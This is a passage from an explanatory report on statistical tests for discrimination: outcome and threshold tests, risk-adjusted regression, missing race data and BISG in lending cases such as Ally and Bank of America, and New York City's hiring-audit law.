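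Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants within the same county. This comparison can still reveal redlining if a lender favours some neighbourhoods in a county over others, but it would hide a lender's harsher treatment of a whole county. An analyst who is unsure about a control can report the gap with and without it, and the lender then has to justify the difference.

### Different questions need different controls

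An analyst testing for disparate treatment checks whether race changed the decision, usually with a "kitchen sink" regression that controls for everything the decision-maker may have considered except obvious stand-ins for race. A test for disparate impact should control only for factors relevant to a legitimate aim, such as getting the loan repaid.

Jung and colleagues describe how courts assess disparate impact in three stages. The plaintiff first shows that a policy disproportionately harms a group. The defendant then tries to justify the policy, and the plaintiff can still win by identifying a workable alternative that does less harm. An analyst who controls for the disputed policy at the start has assumed that the defendant's justification is valid.

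A lender that avoids a neighbourhood because of its residents' race is discriminating deliberately, but a regression that controls for neighbourhood won't show it. So even a regulator that cares only about intentional discrimination should be wary of this control.

Controlling for every available variable is even less informative when software makes the decisions. If a program doesn't receive the applicant's race and always gives the same answer to the same inputs, there can be no racial gap among applicants with identical inputs, even if the program has learned to be biased. In *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions*, Tenev (2024) added simulated bias against Hispanic applicants to the decisions on about 2.07 million real mortgage applications from 2018. A machine-learning model trained on those decisions reproduced the bias without using ethnicity, because other underwriting variables were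 sufficiently correlated with it.

President Trump has ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Banks and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, see the order as an immediate obstacle to dealing with discriminatory AI. Opponents of disparate-impact liability could answer that a program with no racial input has treated nobody differently because of race. Better statistical analysis won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the law should prohibit.

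Sorting factors into justified and unjustified ones is also too crude. A diploma probably predicts job performance a little, even among equally experienced workers. An analysis that leaves it out ignores that information, but one that controls for it hides the disparity that results when a company gives it far too much weight.

### Judging decisions by how they turn out

An *outcome test* avoids the choice of controls by comparing how approved applicants in each group later perform. As Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), the economist Gary Becker reasoned that if a lender approves only exceptionally qualified minority applicants, those applicants should repay more often than white borrowers. The analyst doesn't need to know which factors the lender considered, because their effect is already reflected in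 who gets a loan.

Jung and colleagues use an example to show how Becker's test can fail. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. The lender can tell the safer applicants from the riskier ones and approves everyone above 90%. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%. An analyst using the test would conclude that the lender had set a higher bar for Black applicants, although the bar was the same.

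The test can also miss discrimination. Suppose white applicants have a 98% or 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants have a 96%, 92% or 50% chance. A lender requires at least a 90% chance from white applicants but 95% from Black applicants, so it unfairly rejects every Black applicant with a 92% chance. Its white borrowers repay more often than its Black borrowers (98% against 96%), so the analyst would think the lender had favoured Black applicants.

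Both errors arise because the lender's standard determines what happens to borderline applicants, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone approved, including people far above that standard. Economists call this the *infra-marginality* problem, and it is why Browne and Tootell rejected the argument from average default rates in the dispute over Boston.

Even together, approval rates and results don't always show which group faces a harsher standard. Simoiu and colleagues describe two imaginary police forces that search drivers when the chance of finding contraband passes a threshold. Both use a 30% threshold for red drivers, but the first uses 35% for blue drivers and the second uses 25%. The first force is therefore harsher on red drivers, and the second is harsher on blue drivers. Yet both search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and both find contraband in 39% of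 their searches of red drivers and 44% of their searches of blue drivers. The statistics match because it is easier to tell which of the second force's blue drivers are carrying contraband.

Default rates are also harder to interpret when the government insures or guarantees a mortgage. Default then costs the lender much less than it costs the insurer, so the chance of default is a poor guide to whether the lender wanted the business. A lender may approve a risky applicant who meets the programme's rules, earn its fees and pass on most of any loss. Two groups could default equally often while the lender made much more money from one of them, perhaps because it charged them higher fees. An outcome test would have to compare the lender's expected return from each group, including fees, the cost of chasing late payments and any loss that the insurance doesn't cover.

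### Repairing the outcome test

Simoiu and colleagues developed the *threshold test* to estimate the standard itself. They assume that an officer judges each driver's chance of carrying contraband and searches if that chance exceeds a threshold for the driver's race. They then estimate the thresholds, and the spread of chances in each group, that best fit the search rates and success rates in many police departments at once.

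Different combinations can fit one department equally well, so the model also assumes that each group's spread of risk in a department combines a racial effect common to all departments with a departmental effect common to all races. The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments and found that infra-marginality made the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice. But the test's results depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk distribution that can't be fully checked against the data.

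*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler method that needs only approval and repayment rates. The test indicates discrimination against a group only if the group's members are less likely to get a loan and those who get one are more likely to repay it.

If Black applicants are approved less often but repay more often once approved, the analyst can conclude that they face a higher bar without knowing which group is stronger. If Black applicants are the stronger group, the lender would approve more of them under an equal standard, so their lower approval rate means they face a higher bar. If they are the weaker group, those approved under an equal standard would repay less often, so their higher repayment rate also means they face a higher bar.

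The proof requires that the Black share of applicants steadily rises or falls as the chance of repayment increases. Roughly, lenders must find it equally hard to judge both groups. The earlier example with chances of 95% and 99% breaks this condition. If 80% of its white applicants and 60% of its Black applicants are of the stronger type, Black applicants get fewer loans and repay more often, so the combined test also wrongly indicates discrimination.

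Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on online lending, law-school applicants, criminal defendants and police searches. In simulations based on those data, the combined test was almost always right when it was conclusive. The condition may be less likely to hold in mortgage lending. Tenev cites Blattner and Nelson's finding that credit scores predict repayment less accurately for minority groups, which may make those applicants harder for lenders to judge.

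The researchers applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022. In this setting, the test indicates discrimination when officers search a group more often and find contraband less often. The researchers found evidence of discrimination against Black people at 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. When comparing white people with Black people, the ordinary outcome test would have indicated discrimination against white people at about a third of the agencies.

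The combined test is often inconclusive when the groups' average risks differ a lot, and it doesn't measure how large the discrimination is. It would work well for screening lenders, since a regulator could run it on each lender's totals, but it needs repayment data, and HMDA reports end with the lending decision.

### Comparing people at equal risk

*Risk-adjusted regression* uses results to decide how much weight each recorded factor deserves. It has three steps:

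1. The analyst uses all the recorded information to estimate each person's risk, such as the chance that an applicant would default.
2. The analyst compares decisions on people of different races with the same estimated risk, without controlling for the other factors separately.
3. The analyst checks how far the answer could change if the risk estimates are wrong because the decision-maker knew something that the data omit.

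A factor affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts risk. If a diploma barely predicts performance, a company can't use it to explain a large racial gap in promotions.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million pedestrian stops that New York police made from 2008 to 2011. They studied frisks, in which an officer pats down someone's outer clothing. Officers may legally frisk someone only if they believe the person has a weapon, so a frisk has a clear aim and a measurable result. The researchers used frisks from 2008 and 2009 to model the chance of finding a weapon, then estimated that chance for everyone stopped in the next two years, frisked or not.

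Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic ones. The choice of controls made a large difference:

| Factors held equal | Odds of a frisk compared with white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

The kitchen-sink regression gives the smallest gap because it controls for officers' reasons for frisking, including poor ones. Officers often recorded "furtive movements", for example, which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk makes the gap larger than the raw one, since the white pedestrians police stopped were more likely to be armed. The model's average estimate of the chance that a stopped pedestrian had a weapon was 2.7% for white pedestrians, 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians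 and 1.5% for Black pedestrians.

The researchers also simulated stops in which race had no direct effect on frisks but officers relied on factors only loosely related to weapons. After adjusting for risk, the true odds of being frisked were 1.6 times as high for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians. The researchers' method recovered these figures almost exactly, while the kitchen-sink regression found little difference between the groups.

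For the third step, they supposed that officers had noticed something unrecorded that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and could be more common in one race than another. To test whether tripling was extreme enough, they deleted 20 recorded circumstances from the artificial data and found that the resulting range still contained the true answer. In the real data, Black and Hispanic pedestrians remained more likely to be frisked than equally risky white pedestrians.

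Police might have good reasons to frisk more readily in some places. When precinct and type of location were held equal, the figure for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2.0, while the figure for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6. In a later analysis, Jung and colleagues divided the precincts into three groups by the race of the people stopped there. The gap appeared in all three groups but was less robust in the precincts with the fewest white people. There, an average error of 0.7 percentage points in estimated risk could mean that the true gap is reversed, or that it is about ten times as large.

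A single average can also hide differences within a group. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how much weight the analyst gives each level of risk.

### Results seen only for approved people

All of these methods depend on results that exist only for some people. A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Tenev avoided this problem by modelling approvals instead of repayment, but such a model can't show whether the lender's standards were justified.

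Risk estimates can be wrong because rejected applicants have no repayment records. Suppose a group of applicants have the same recorded finances, but half have large savings and a 95% chance of repaying, while the other half have small savings and an 80% chance. The lender sees the savings and approves only the first half. The analyst can't see the savings and has repayment records only for the approved half, so the model estimates a 95% chance for everyone in the group. If Black applicants are more likely to have small savings, their denials will look unjustified even if the lender's rule was sensible. The third step of risk-adjusted regression uses assumptions to limit this error, but it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

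Another approach uses the fact that some decision-makers are more lenient than others. Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to a strict underwriter and a lenient one, each of whom gets 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants. The lenient underwriter approves everyone the strict one would, plus some more:

| Applicants | Strict: approved (defaults) | Lenient: approved (defaults) | Extra approvals | Extra defaults |
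|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 850 (12) | 950 (37) | 100 | 25 |
| Black | 800 (24) | 900 (39) | 100 | 15 |

The extra applicants approved are the borderline ones. Among them, 25% of white borrowers default, compared with 15% of Black borrowers, which suggests that both underwriters take greater risks on white applicants. The ordinary outcome test would give the opposite result, because white borrowers default less often on average with either underwriter.

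Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this idea in 2018 to study bail decisions. Gaebler and Goel consider the approach statistically compelling, but it works only if cases reach decision-makers roughly at random and the data identify who decided each one. Bhutta and colleagues' comparison of strict and lenient lenders doesn't meet the first condition, because borrowers choose where to apply.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull later compared error rates, also in bail decisions. Differences in leniency between decision-makers can help here too. If success rates follow a steady trend as decision-makers approve more people, the analyst can extend the trend to estimate the success rate if they approved everyone. In lending, the analyst could then compare across races how often lenders refuse people who would have repaid.

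Jung and colleagues object that this brings infra-marginality back, because the lender knows an applicant's risk but not whether they will repay. Suppose again that 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants are in the stronger type in the example with chances of 95% and 99%. The lender applies one standard, yet it refuses about 12% of the white applicants who would have repaid and 25% of the Black ones. Jung and colleagues would see no double standard. Someone who cares about access to credit could reply that creditworthy Black applicants are twice as likely to be refused, and that the lender should look for better ways to recognise them. Error rates can measure that burden, but they can't show that the lender held the two groups to different standards.

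### When the recorded result is biased

Results can also reflect earlier unfairness. If a lender charges Black borrowers more, some will default because of the higher payments, and a model trained on those defaults will rate similar applicants as riskier. The lender's later denials would appear justified. Tenev similarly notes that the information lenders use to judge risk can reflect discrimination by employers or appraisers. An analyst can reduce the problem by choosing a result that the decision-maker has little influence over. For a police frisk, whether the officer found a weapon is a better measure than whether the officer made an arrest, because the officer decides whether to arrest.

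An accurate analysis can still miss discrimination if the decision-maker chooses which cases to record. The NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023) found no significant racial differences in frisk rates among recorded stops after a court ordered the New York police to change their practices. But officers hadn't recorded some stops. After adjusting for these, the monitor's analysis found that from 2016 to 2019, Black people were 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to be frisked than white people and others.

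## What happens when people, or their race, are missing from the data?

Loan officers, like police officers, can keep cases out of the record. If a loan officer discourages someone from applying during the first phone call, the lender has no application to report under HMDA.

### People who never apply

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people enquire about a mortgage. The groups are equally qualified. In each, the lender would approve 800 strong candidates and deny 200 weak ones. All the white enquirers apply, so the lender denies 20% of them and makes 800 loans. But its loan officers put off 200 of the Black enquirers, perhaps by not returning their calls. The reported denial rate then depends on which 200 they were:

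| Black enquirers put off | Applications | Denials | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak, 100 strong | 800 | 100 (12.5%) | 700 |
| 40 weak, 160 strong | 800 | 160 (20%) | 640 |
| 200 strong | 800 | 200 (25%) | 600 |

In the first row, Black enquirers lose 100 loans, but their denial rate is lower than the white rate. A regulator who looked only at denials might think the lender favoured them. In the second row, they lose 160 loans and the two groups' denial rates are identical.

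Comparing applicants with equal credit doesn't solve the problem, because this lender approves every strong applicant and denies every weak one, so the residual gap is zero in all three rows. Loans per enquirer would reveal the harm (70% against 80% in the first row), but HMDA data doesn't include enquiries. Regulators look for redlining by comparing a lender's applications with its competitors', but that won't help if the competitors discourage people too. The same problem would exist if an AI agent handled the first enquiry.

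### Evidence on discouragement

Researchers can test how lenders respond to a first contact by posing as customers. For *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending* (Hanson, Hawley and colleagues, 2016), researchers sent each of 5,181 US loan officers two email enquiries, a week apart, in spring 2012. The senders had names such as Brendan Nelson or Jamal Washington, and some emails mentioned a credit score. The researchers assigned the names at random, so differences in the senders' finances can't explain a difference in replies.

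Loan officers answered 68.3% of emails from senders with typically white names and 65.7% from senders with typically Black names. They were also more likely to follow up with senders with white names and gave them more details about loans. The researchers calculate that a Black name had the same effect on replies as a credit score 71 points lower, though a difference of that size changed the reply rate by only a few percentage points.

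Most of the unanswered emails had nothing to do with race. Among the 3,882 officers who received emails from one white sender and one Black sender, 17.9% replied only to the white sender and 16.1% replied only to the Black sender. The difference is 1.8% of officers, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time. Nobody could tell from a single officer's two emails whether that officer discriminated, because the pattern, as with loan denials, appears only across thousands of cases.

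If everyone who got no reply gave up, about 26 more Black enquirers than white enquirers would drop out per 1,000 of each. That is similar to the 2-point residual gap in denials that Bhutta and colleagues found. Many people would write to another lender, so the real loss from unanswered emails is probably smaller. But the experiment ended with the email exchange, so it couldn't measure how officers treat people in later conversations.

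Bhutta and colleagues looked for discouragement at the next step. When a lender checks someone's credit for a mortgage, that person's credit file records an enquiry. The researchers counted these enquiries in the National Mortgage Database, a sample of 5% of US mortgages linked to credit records, and compared them with HMDA applications from the middle of 2020. If lenders were turning Black borrowers away after the credit check, Black borrowers should have fewer applications per enquiry than white borrowers.

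The researchers found no consistent bias. Black borrowers with low or middling credit scores had somewhat more applications per enquiry than similar white borrowers, and those with high scores had about the same. Hispanic borrowers had fewer at every score level, although the database may include too many Hispanic borrowers, which would lower their ratio of applications to enquiries. In every group, people with low scores were much less likely to go on to apply. The researchers also checked whether lenders were less willing to run a credit check on minority borrowers. Just over 20% of borrowers had at least one check during those months, with little difference by race.

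This is reasonable evidence against large-scale discouragement, but only for people who already had a mortgage. The database doesn't include would-be first-time buyers who never got a mortgage, and they may be the easiest to discourage. The researchers also compared total counts instead of following individuals from enquiry to application, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the email experiment.

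An analyst's choice of sample can also leave people out. Bhutta and colleagues' main estimate excludes applications without a software recommendation. Lenders are very likely to deny such applications, and minority applicants are more likely to have one. If lenders were skipping the software because of an applicant's race, the main estimate would be too low. But adding these applications hardly changed the gap among applicants with similar finances, so excluding them probably has little effect on the estimate.

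### Applications without a race

Lenders must ask mortgage applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, but applicants can decline to answer. If they decline in person, the lender has to fill in the answer based on the applicant's appearance or surname. If they decline by phone, by post or online, the lender reports that the applicant didn't provide the information, as the CFPB explains.

Race and ethnicity were absent from 11.9% of the 2018 and 2019 applications that Lewis-Faupel and Tenev studied. The applicants concerned are not a random sample. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, they compare with other applicants as follows:

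| | White | Black | Race missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5.5 million | 0.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Average credit score | 726 | 685 | 718 |
| Software recommends against | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| Lender denies | 8% | 18% | 15% |

Applicants with no recorded race have characteristics much more like those of white applicants than like those of Black applicants, but lenders deny them almost as often as Black applicants. The gap between their denial rate and that of white applicants partly reflects the lenders they use and the loans they want. With all the controls, that gap falls from 6.3 percentage points to 1.7.

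Suppose 100,000 of these 1.2 million applications came from Black applicants. If lenders denied 30% of them, the overall Black denial rate would be about 19.5% instead of 18%. If lenders denied 10%, the overall rate would be about 17%. Either change is small compared with a raw gap of 9 or 10 points, but a similar error in the residual gap, which is only 2 points, could change the conclusion.

Race is missing far more often when one lender buys a loan from another, because the buyer may leave out the borrower's demographic details. NCRC found that these details were missing for 12% of newly made loans in 2023 and over 90% of purchased loans. It says buyers spend staff time deleting details that the first lender already collected, so ending the practice would improve the data and save work. The deletions make it harder to see who is getting loans. By NCRC's count, more than 500,000 loans appear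 in the 2023 data only as purchases, with almost nothing about the borrower. The deletions don't affect denial rates, because the buyer didn't decide on the application.

Some of the missing answers are the lender's fault. According to the CFPB, half of all lenders supply demographic information for at least 94.3% of their applications and loans, not counting purchased loans and unfinished applications. A small group of outliers, which tend to be larger lenders, filed 79% of the records that lacked this information from 2018 to 2022. In 2022, more than 7,000 loan officers reported that at least 95% of their applicants had declined to answer. Since most applicants do answer, the CFPB suspected that many of these officers were making false reports or discouraging people from answering.

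### Bank of America

Bank of America had already noticed the problem in 2013, when it found that about 13% of applications in one of its two lending divisions lacked this information, compared with about 10% at other large banks, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023). That division's loan officers worked mostly in or near branches, and the bank didn't record their calls. In July 2013 it began a monthly report on how often each of these officers recorded that an applicant had declined to provide the information.

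The bank-wide rate fell from 13% to 6% by early 2016. The bank then stopped the monthly reports, and the rate rose to 9% within a year and 17% by the start of 2020. After one customer complained that year, the bank reviewed its records and found 113 loan officers who had marked every applicant as declining for three months in a row. It later found roughly 290 more who had done the same in some three-month period between 2016 and 2021. The CFPB concluded that these and other officers had never asked the questions.

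The bank restarted the reports, retrained its staff and began recording calls, and the rate quickly dropped to near its earlier level. If about 6% of applicants really decline to answer, nearly two thirds of the missing answers at the start of 2020 were false. The bank received over 300,000 applications a year, so a rate of 17% for a full year would mean more than 30,000 false entries.

The CFPB fined the bank $12 million, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order doesn't accuse the bank of hiding discrimination. The officers may just have wanted shorter phone calls, since the bank's script required them to read out every category of race and ethnicity. Either way, regulators couldn't use those officers' records to check for discrimination.

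Monitoring the rate took few resources and seems to have worked, but an officer under pressure to reduce the number of missing answers could make some up. The order therefore also required the bank to record calls and audit a sample of them. In 2023, the bank checked calls on which officers claimed to have collected the information and found that some officers still hadn't asked for it. The CFPB ended the order in June 2025, and its *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) states that the bank had met its obligations. The order was due to last until at least November 2028, according to National Mortgage News' *Bank of America exits CFPB monitoring three years early*.

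### Estimating race from a name and address

For car loans and most other credit, lenders generally aren't allowed to collect borrowers' race at all, so regulators have had to estimate it. The CFPB's method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and the CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) explains how it works. It starts with the racial make-up of people with the borrower's surname, taken from the census, and adjusts it for where the borrower lives:

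P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a borrower's surname are Black and half are white. The borrower lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents but one in 40,000 of its white residents. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the probability that the borrower is Black rises from 50% to 80%, or odds of four to one.

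The CFPB tested the method on mortgage applicants who had reported their race. It found that the estimates correlated highly with the applicants' own answers and were more accurate than estimates from surname or address alone. But car buyers may differ from mortgage applicants, so the method could be less accurate for them.

The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This can be wrong, for example if Black families with a particular surname are concentrated in one state. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites Greengard and Gelman, who discuss the bias this causes and propose using state voter files, which show how often each surname occurs in each place.

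### The case against Ally

The CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG in what was then the largest federal settlement over discrimination in car loans, with Ally, one of the biggest car lenders. Ally bought loans from more than 12,000 dealers. It set a minimum interest rate for each customer based on risk, then let the dealer add up to 2.5 percentage points and share the extra revenue.

The agencies analysed more than 800,000 loans from April 2011 to March 2012. They estimated that dealers added 0.29 percentage points more to interest rates for Black borrowers than for similar white borrowers, 0.20 more for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 more for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. For a Black borrower, this came to just over $300 in extra interest over the life of the loan, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013). Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty,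 without admitting or denying the findings.

Ally's minimum rate already reflected the borrower's risk, so missing credit data should matter less here than in a study of denials. Ally and the agencies still disagreed about which other factors to control for. Ally suggested some, but the agencies decided it hadn't shown that those factors reflected legitimate business needs.

The industry also objected to the estimates of race. *Fair Lending: Implications for the Indirect Auto Finance Market*, a study by Charles River Associates for the lenders' trade group AFSA, argues that errors in BISG probably make racial gaps look larger than they are. It found that business factors and corrections for these errors largely explained the differences in what dealers charged. Although the industry paid for the study, its claim about the direction of the error deserves a proper answer, because people often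 assume that mislabelling makes gaps look smaller.

### Which way does the error run?

Suppose an analyst labels each loan applicant as Black or white. Of those labelled Black, 70% are Black and 30% are white. Of those labelled white, 5% are Black and 95% are white. The lender denies 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, a true gap of 10 points. The denial rate is 17% among those labelled Black (70% × 20% + 30% × 10%) and 10.5% among those labelled white (5% × 20% + 95% × 10%). The measured gap is 6.5 points, because each labelled group includes some people of the other race.

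This calculation works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to the decision. Suppose the analyst labels people by neighbourhood, with the same results, and the lender also decides by neighbourhood. It denies 20% of applicants from the mostly Black area and 10% from the mostly white one, whatever their race. The measured gap is 10 points. But the mostly Black area includes 300 white people, who face the higher denial rate, and the mostly white area includes 50 Black people, who face the lower one. The true gap is 6.9 points (19.3% for Black applicants against 12.4% for white applicants), so the labels now exaggerate it.

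An analyst can avoid labels by using the probabilities themselves. One way is to put them into a regression, as the agencies did with Ally. Another is to count a person with a 70% chance of being Black as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a white one. Neither works in both cases:

| Gap in points | Lender decides by race | Lender decides by neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 10 | 6.9 |
| Comparing labels | 6.5 | 10 |
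| Probabilities in a regression | 10 | 15.4 |
| Counting people in fractions | 4.5 | 6.9 |

The regression gives the exact gap if the lender decides by race, but more than doubles it if the lender decides by neighbourhood. Counting people in fractions is exact if the lender decides by neighbourhood, but wrong if it decides by race. To choose between the two methods, the analyst would need to know which of these the lender is doing, and that is often what the analyst is trying to find out.

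For Ally, the regression could have overstated the gap if dealers in mostly Black areas charged all their customers more. BISG also uses surnames, so its error should be smaller than in this example, which uses only neighbourhood. The industry was right that the error could overstate the gap, but the example doesn't show that it did. Disagreement continued long after the settlement. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) disputes a newer study by Lanning, which also used BISG and found racial gaps.

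### From groups to individuals

Republicans in Congress took up the industry's complaints. In a November 2015 report, the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee cited the CFPB's internal documents and called its method "prone to significant error", according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. House committee report slams CFPB for campaign against vehicle finance companies*. The committee didn't adopt the report. In 2018 Congress and President Trump cancelled the CFPB's guidance on car lending but left the Equal Credit Opportunity Act unchanged.

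A second Republican report, in January 2016, criticised the plan for distributing the $80 million. The committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, wanted the payments suspended until someone verified that the recipients were eligible, according to Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB's Auto-Lending Policies* (2016).

Auto Finance News reports that Marc Elliott, the Rand Corporation researcher who developed BISG, has said it was designed for comparing large groups and that guessing one person's race is "an inherently harder question". An analyst who knows how often the labels are wrong may be able to correct a group's average, but still won't know which individuals are mislabelled. If a regulator paid everyone labelled Black in the example above, 300 white people would receive money and 50 Black people would get nothing.

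## What have reporting rules for automated systems outside lending achieved?

Missing data on race also weakens New York City's reporting rule for hiring software, which requires results by race and sex but doesn't make anyone collect those facts from every applicant. Two other reporting rules for automated systems cover vehicle crashes in the United States and the removal of online content in the European Union. Each lacks other information that an analyst would need to interpret the reports.

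### New York's hiring audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

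The main statistic is the *impact ratio*, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group, as the four-fifths rule does. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8.

When a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This comparison may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could have similar shares above the median but very different shares interviewed.

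The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that it imposes no duty on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can comply by posting that result, but could still be breaking other discrimination laws.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

Few employers have posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The rate was also 5% among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, until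 November 2024, and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer bases 40% of its decision on a software score and 30% each on a CV and a test, but not if it gives the same three criteria equal weight. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's view of them.

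*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool in use, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. Even specialists misread the figures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) calls the 391 "covered employers", but the students had no way to establish whether the law covered them.

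Mortgage lenders have less room for interpretation, because a regulator can check whether they meet the reporting thresholds.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. A rejected applicant could use a low published ratio as evidence in court, while the city's fine for not posting is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if someone proves that the law applied. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The published audits are therefore probably more favourable than the unpublished ones.

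Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different reports in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of 116 audits. The results differ partly because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits. If 2% of ratios were low and these were scattered at random, roughly half of all reports with about 30 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

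### What the ratios can hide

Many audits leave out applicants whose race or sex the auditor doesn't know. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 90 of 200 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If all of them were Black, the ratio including them would be 0.60 if the tool rejected them all (90 of 300 selected) and 1.27 if it selected them all (190 of 300).

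Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the unlikely worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the same group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still too high for a reader to treat a published ratio as certain.

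Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, which can't show anything about how the tool treats people.

Pooling results across jobs can hide large differences between them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million applications processed by one vendor, pymetrics, from 2018 to 2022. The vendor's software scored people on how they played online games. Across all jobs, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the usual 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. When the researchers tested each job separately, about 11% of the 772 positions with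 enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 that was unlikely to be due to chance, even after correcting for the number of tests. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

Race was missing for about 60% of the people in the data, and many applicants lived outside the United States, so the exact figures may not apply to New York. But equal overall selection rates can hide differences between positions there too. For example, a tool that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal selection rates overall. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately, and note that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between overall rates and rates for each position.

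The rules also don't specify whether the auditor should test the software alone or the whole hiring process, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). This matters because people choose what the software searches for and what to do with its results. *Applied and Filtered* studied Barcelona's public employment agency, where hiring rates by gender looked fair overall. It followed candidates through each stage and found five disparities, which arose from things like the keywords staff chose and how employers picked from the shortlist.

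### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city department that enforces the law relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

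All 32 companies had already published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. It looked at employers that posted nothing only if someone complained, and job applicants are unlikely to complain about software that the employer never mentioned.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that it accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts these bias audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

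Enforcement may now become tougher. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff and a new data-analysis division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. More staff would help the city check the audits it can find, but to find the missing ones it would have to ask employers how much weight they give their software. The department has agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations, which could answer this, though it would first have to choose which employers to ask.

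*Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they don't know how many employers use these tools or how the unpublished audits turned out.

### Crashes without miles

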